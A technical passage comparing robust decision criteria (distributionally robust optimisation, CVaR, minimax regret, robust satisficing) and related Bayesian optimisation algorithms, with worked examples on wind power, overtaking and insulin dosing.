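The method was tested on hourly wind-power data from 2013 and 2014. A producer promises an amount of energy x for the next hour before knowing the actual output. Promised energy earns 1 per unit, surplus energy earns 0.1, and each unit promised but not delivered costs 5. The reference distribution comes from the previous 48 hours.

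A producer who knew the distribution would promise an amount that output would fall below about 15 per cent of the time, because promising one more unit gains 0.9 if the wind is strong enough and loses 5 otherwise. StableOpt was too conservative to do well on either revenue or distributionally robust regret, while the new method had almost no robust regret. However, StableOpt needs a set of possible outputs instead of a set of distributions, and the experimenters had no standard way to choose the set of outputs.

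Randomising could not have helped the producer because revenue is concave in x. Distributionally robust optimisation can therefore make the choice less conservative in some problems where a mixed strategy cannot.

The learner must know 𝒰 in advance or know how to construct it from data. The algorithm also solves a convex programme with one variable per parameter, which limits it to fairly small parameter sets.

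### Averaging over the worst outcomes

A decision-maker who trusts the estimated distribution can judge an action by part of it. Conditional value at risk averages over the worst fraction α of outcomes:

CVaR_α(x) = (1/α) ∫₀^α v_u(x) du,

where v_u(x) is the lowest payoff b such that f(x, θ) is at most b with probability at least u. At α = 1 this is the ordinary expected payoff, and as α approaches 0 it approaches the worst case for a finite set of parameters that all have positive probability.

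If the slower car steers left with probability 0.1, always overtaking on the left has a payoff of 0 in the worst tenth of outcomes and 1 in the rest. Its CVaR is 1 − 0.1/α when α is at least 0.1. With α = 0.2 the CVaR is 0.5, which is better than braking, but with α = 0.1 it is 0. The planner switches from braking to overtaking when α exceeds one seventh.

For a single action, CVaR is the same as a distributionally robust criterion in which no parameter can be more than 1/α times as likely as estimated. Choosing α = 0.2 therefore has the same effect as allowing the probability of steering left to be as high as 0.5.

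The two criteria differ when the planner tosses a coin. With α = 0.15, the coin has a CVaR of 0 because half of its outcomes are 0. But under the corresponding limit of two thirds on the probability of steering left, the coin guarantees an expected payoff of 0.5, more than any single action does. CVaR includes unlucky tosses in the worst outcomes, while the distributionally robust criterion averages over the toss. This is consistent with Delage, Kuhn and Wiesemann's result that CVaR is randomisation-proof when the distribution is known.

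Value at risk, v_α(x), does not measure how bad the worst outcomes are. At α = 0.2, overtaking on the left has a value at risk of 1 even if a blocked overtake causes a crash with a payoff of −5. The possible crash would lower the CVaR of overtaking on the left to −2, so a planner who used CVaR would brake.

#### Random widths in the search

Inatsu gives one algorithm for many such measures, including the expected payoff, the worst case, value at risk and CVaR. The learner calculates confidence bounds for f and converts them into bounds for the chosen measure. The bounds for f extend √β uncertainties either side of the estimate, and the formula for the random β is

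β = 2 log N + ξ.

N is the number of pairs of actions and parameters, and ξ has a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom, whose mean is 2. On the driving grid of 1,331 pairs, √β would be about 4.

The random draw affects only which pairs the learner tests, so it does not bring the higher guarantee of a mixed strategy.

For the measures listed above, the expected shortfall, averaged over t rounds, is at most

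4 √(C γ_t / t), where C = (4 log N + 4) / log(1 + s⁻²).

This assumes that f is a random draw from the Gaussian process. With noise of 0.5 and an illustrative γ_t of 10, reducing the bound to 0.1 on the driving grid takes about 326,000 trials, which is still far more than is practical. A bound that holds with 95 per cent probability is 20 times as large.

The experiments used artificial functions and measurements of silicon ingots for solar cells. On the silicon data, the method did about as well as its competitors after up to 500 trials. Methods with a small fixed β often did well too, but on one artificial function they seemed to get stuck at a local optimum. A random β is occasionally large, which may help a search escape. Inatsu acknowledges that randomising β alone does not greatly improve practical performance.

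### Minimax regret

The regret of an action is the payoff lost by not knowing θ in advance. A decision-maker who uses minimax regret looks for

min over x of [ max over θ of ( max over x′ of f(x′, θ) − f(x, θ) ) ].

In the car table, an overtake on the free side always has a payoff of 1, so each regret is 1 minus the payoff.

| Strategy | Regret if the car steers left | Regret if the car steers right | Maximum |
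|---|---|---|---|
| Overtake left | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Overtake right | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Brake | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Overtake on either side with probability ½ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Braking is again the best single action, and the coin flip improves on it by an amount within the bounds that Mastin, Jaillet and Chin proved for randomised regret. Minimising regret gives the same answer as maximising the worst payoff whenever the best achievable payoff is the same at every parameter.

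The two criteria can differ when some parameters are bad for every action. Suppose the slower car will certainly steer right, but there may be a traffic jam ahead. Overtaking on the left has a payoff of 1 if the road is clear and 0.1 if it is jammed, while braking has payoffs of 0.3 and 0.2. The worst-case criterion selects braking because its payoff in a jam is 0.1 higher. Minimax regret selects overtaking because its maximum regret is 0.1, compared with 0.7 for braking.

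Adding an action that the planner would never choose can reverse this result. Suppose the planner can also take an exit, with a payoff of 0 if the road is clear and 1 if it is jammed.

| Action | Payoff if clear | Payoff if jammed | Maximum regret without the exit | Maximum regret with the exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtake left | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Brake | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Take the exit | 0 | 1 | – | 1 |

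Adding the exit changes the choice from overtaking to braking, even though the planner does not take the exit. The worst-case criterion selects braking with or without the exit available.

Minimax regret needs no probabilities, but it requires knowing the best payoff at every parameter. When the objective is unknown, the learner would have to find a good action for each steering angle as well as one that does reasonably well at all of them.

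### A good-enough payoff under the largest disturbance

Robust satisficing starts from a target payoff g and looks for the action that meets it under the largest disturbance. If a disturbance δ changes the action from x to x + δ, the critical radius of x is

r_g(x) = the largest r such that f(x + δ) ≥ g for every δ of size at most r,

and the decision-maker chooses the action with the largest critical radius. The required input is a target instead of the size of the disturbance.

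Consider again the steering problem in which an error of half a degree ruins the peak at 5 degrees. Suppose every angle between 11 and 13 degrees has a payoff of 0.6. With a target of 0.6, 12 degrees tolerates an error of one degree, while 5 degrees tolerates less than half a degree. With a target of 0.9, only angles very close to 5 degrees qualify, so the planner chooses the fragile peak.

In the car table, the disturbance can be an error in the estimate that one slower car in ten steers left. With a target of 0.6 for the expected payoff, overtaking on the left is the only single action that qualifies, and it meets the target for any probability of steering left up to 0.4. Braking meets a target of 0.3 at every probability, so a low target can make this criterion as cautious as the worst-case criterion. A target of 0.5 rules out braking, and overtaking on the left meets it only if the probability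 of steering left is at most 0.5. The coin meets it at every probability, so satisficing can also gain from randomising.

#### When disturbances occur during learning

The critical radius does not limit how bad the payoff is under larger disturbances. *Robust Satisficing Gaussian Process Bandits Under Adversarial Attacks* therefore also considers fragility, which is the smallest k ≥ 0 such that

f(x + δ) ≥ g − k · d(x, x + δ) for every possible δ,

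where d is the distance between the two actions. An action with low fragility may miss the target by a little, but its payoff falls slowly as the disturbance grows. Replacing the last term by (k · d)^p, with p ≥ 1, gives a range of criteria between the two. Fragility is the case p = 1, and as p grows the choice approaches the one with the largest critical radius.

The paper has an algorithm for each criterion, AdveRS-1 for fragility and AdveRS-2 for the radius. Each applies its criterion's formula to upper confidence bounds and selects the action that looks best. During learning, an adversary disturbs each action, and the learner sees the resulting action.

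For AdveRS-2, the total shortfall of payoffs below the target over T rounds is, with high probability, at most 4β_T √(Tγ_T), provided that some action can meet the target under every disturbance the adversary can make. AdveRS-1 does not need that condition, but its bound has an extra term, B times the sum of the disturbance limits over all rounds. The paper proves that no algorithm can avoid such a term in general.

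In one artificial test, AdveRS-2 learned to meet the target reliably, while StableOpt kept missing it when the disturbance limit it assumed was half or four times the true one. When the true disturbance was too large for any action to meet the target, every method kept falling short, and the intermediate criterion with p = 2 had the smallest shortfall.

In another test, which used a simulator of type 1 diabetes, the learner chose an insulin dose from an announced amount of carbohydrate. The actual amount varied with a standard deviation of 32, roughly the carbohydrate in two slices of bread. Both new algorithms came closer to the glucose target than StableOpt did with a badly chosen radius, but StableOpt did best when its radius equalled the standard deviation. The advantage of satisficing therefore depends on whether a target is easier to specify than a radius. A clinician may well have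 a clear target for blood glucose without knowing how far patients misjudge their meals.

#### When disturbances occur only after deployment

*Maximally Robust Satisficing Bayesian Optimization* looks for the same critical radius but lets the learner control actions exactly during the search. Its example is a cake recipe that professionals develop with accurate scales and home bakers then follow less precisely.

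The MRSBO algorithm chooses trials that reveal the most about which action is most robust and how large its radius is. In practice, it concentrates on the boundary where the payoff equals the target, since the payoff well inside the acceptable region does not affect the radius.

The experiments compared the methods on five functions, each with a low and a high target, using 20 trials per dimension and 30 repetitions. MRSBO's error in the radius rounded to 0.00 in six of the ten cases. AdveRS-2 was slightly better in three cases, but it was given the true largest radius in advance. In a six-dimensional problem, MRSBO worked well with a low target, but an ordinary search for the maximum was more efficient when the target was close to the highest possible payoff. There is no proof yet that MRSBO converges.

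### Matching the remedy to the decision

For a one-off choice, a guarantee about the outcome itself is more useful than one about an average. A worst-case payoff over a smaller set and a critical radius for f itself both give such a guarantee, provided that θ or the disturbance stays within the stated limits. The distributionally robust criterion guarantees only an expected payoff. CVaR takes bad outcomes into account but does not rule them out, so a planner who overtakes on the left because that choice has a CVaR of 0.5 may still get a payoff of 0.

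When an adversary can see the action before choosing θ, a worst-case guarantee over a smaller set still holds, because its formula already allows the worst θ for each action. Distributionally robust optimisation and CVaR would need a separate estimate for each action, because the action can affect how likely each θ is. For example, if slower cars steer left one time in ten overall, but mainly when another car overtakes on the left, the planner's overall estimate is wrong for the action it recommends. Minimax regret favours braking when the adversary can see the action, because the coin's regret rises from 0.5 to 1.

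Some of these rules are also easier than others to explain to the people they affect. A clinician can tell a patient that a dose keeps blood glucose within the target range as long as a meal contains no more than a stated amount of extra carbohydrate. A planner can explain a budget in a similar way, for example by saying that a plan stays affordable if up to 25 of its 100 costs reach their maximum. CVaR requires the clinician to justify both a probability distribution and the choice of α. Minimax regret can be harder to defend, because the recommended treatment may depend on another treatment that nobody intends to use. With a mixed strategy, the clinician would have to explain why two patients with identical readings received different treatments.
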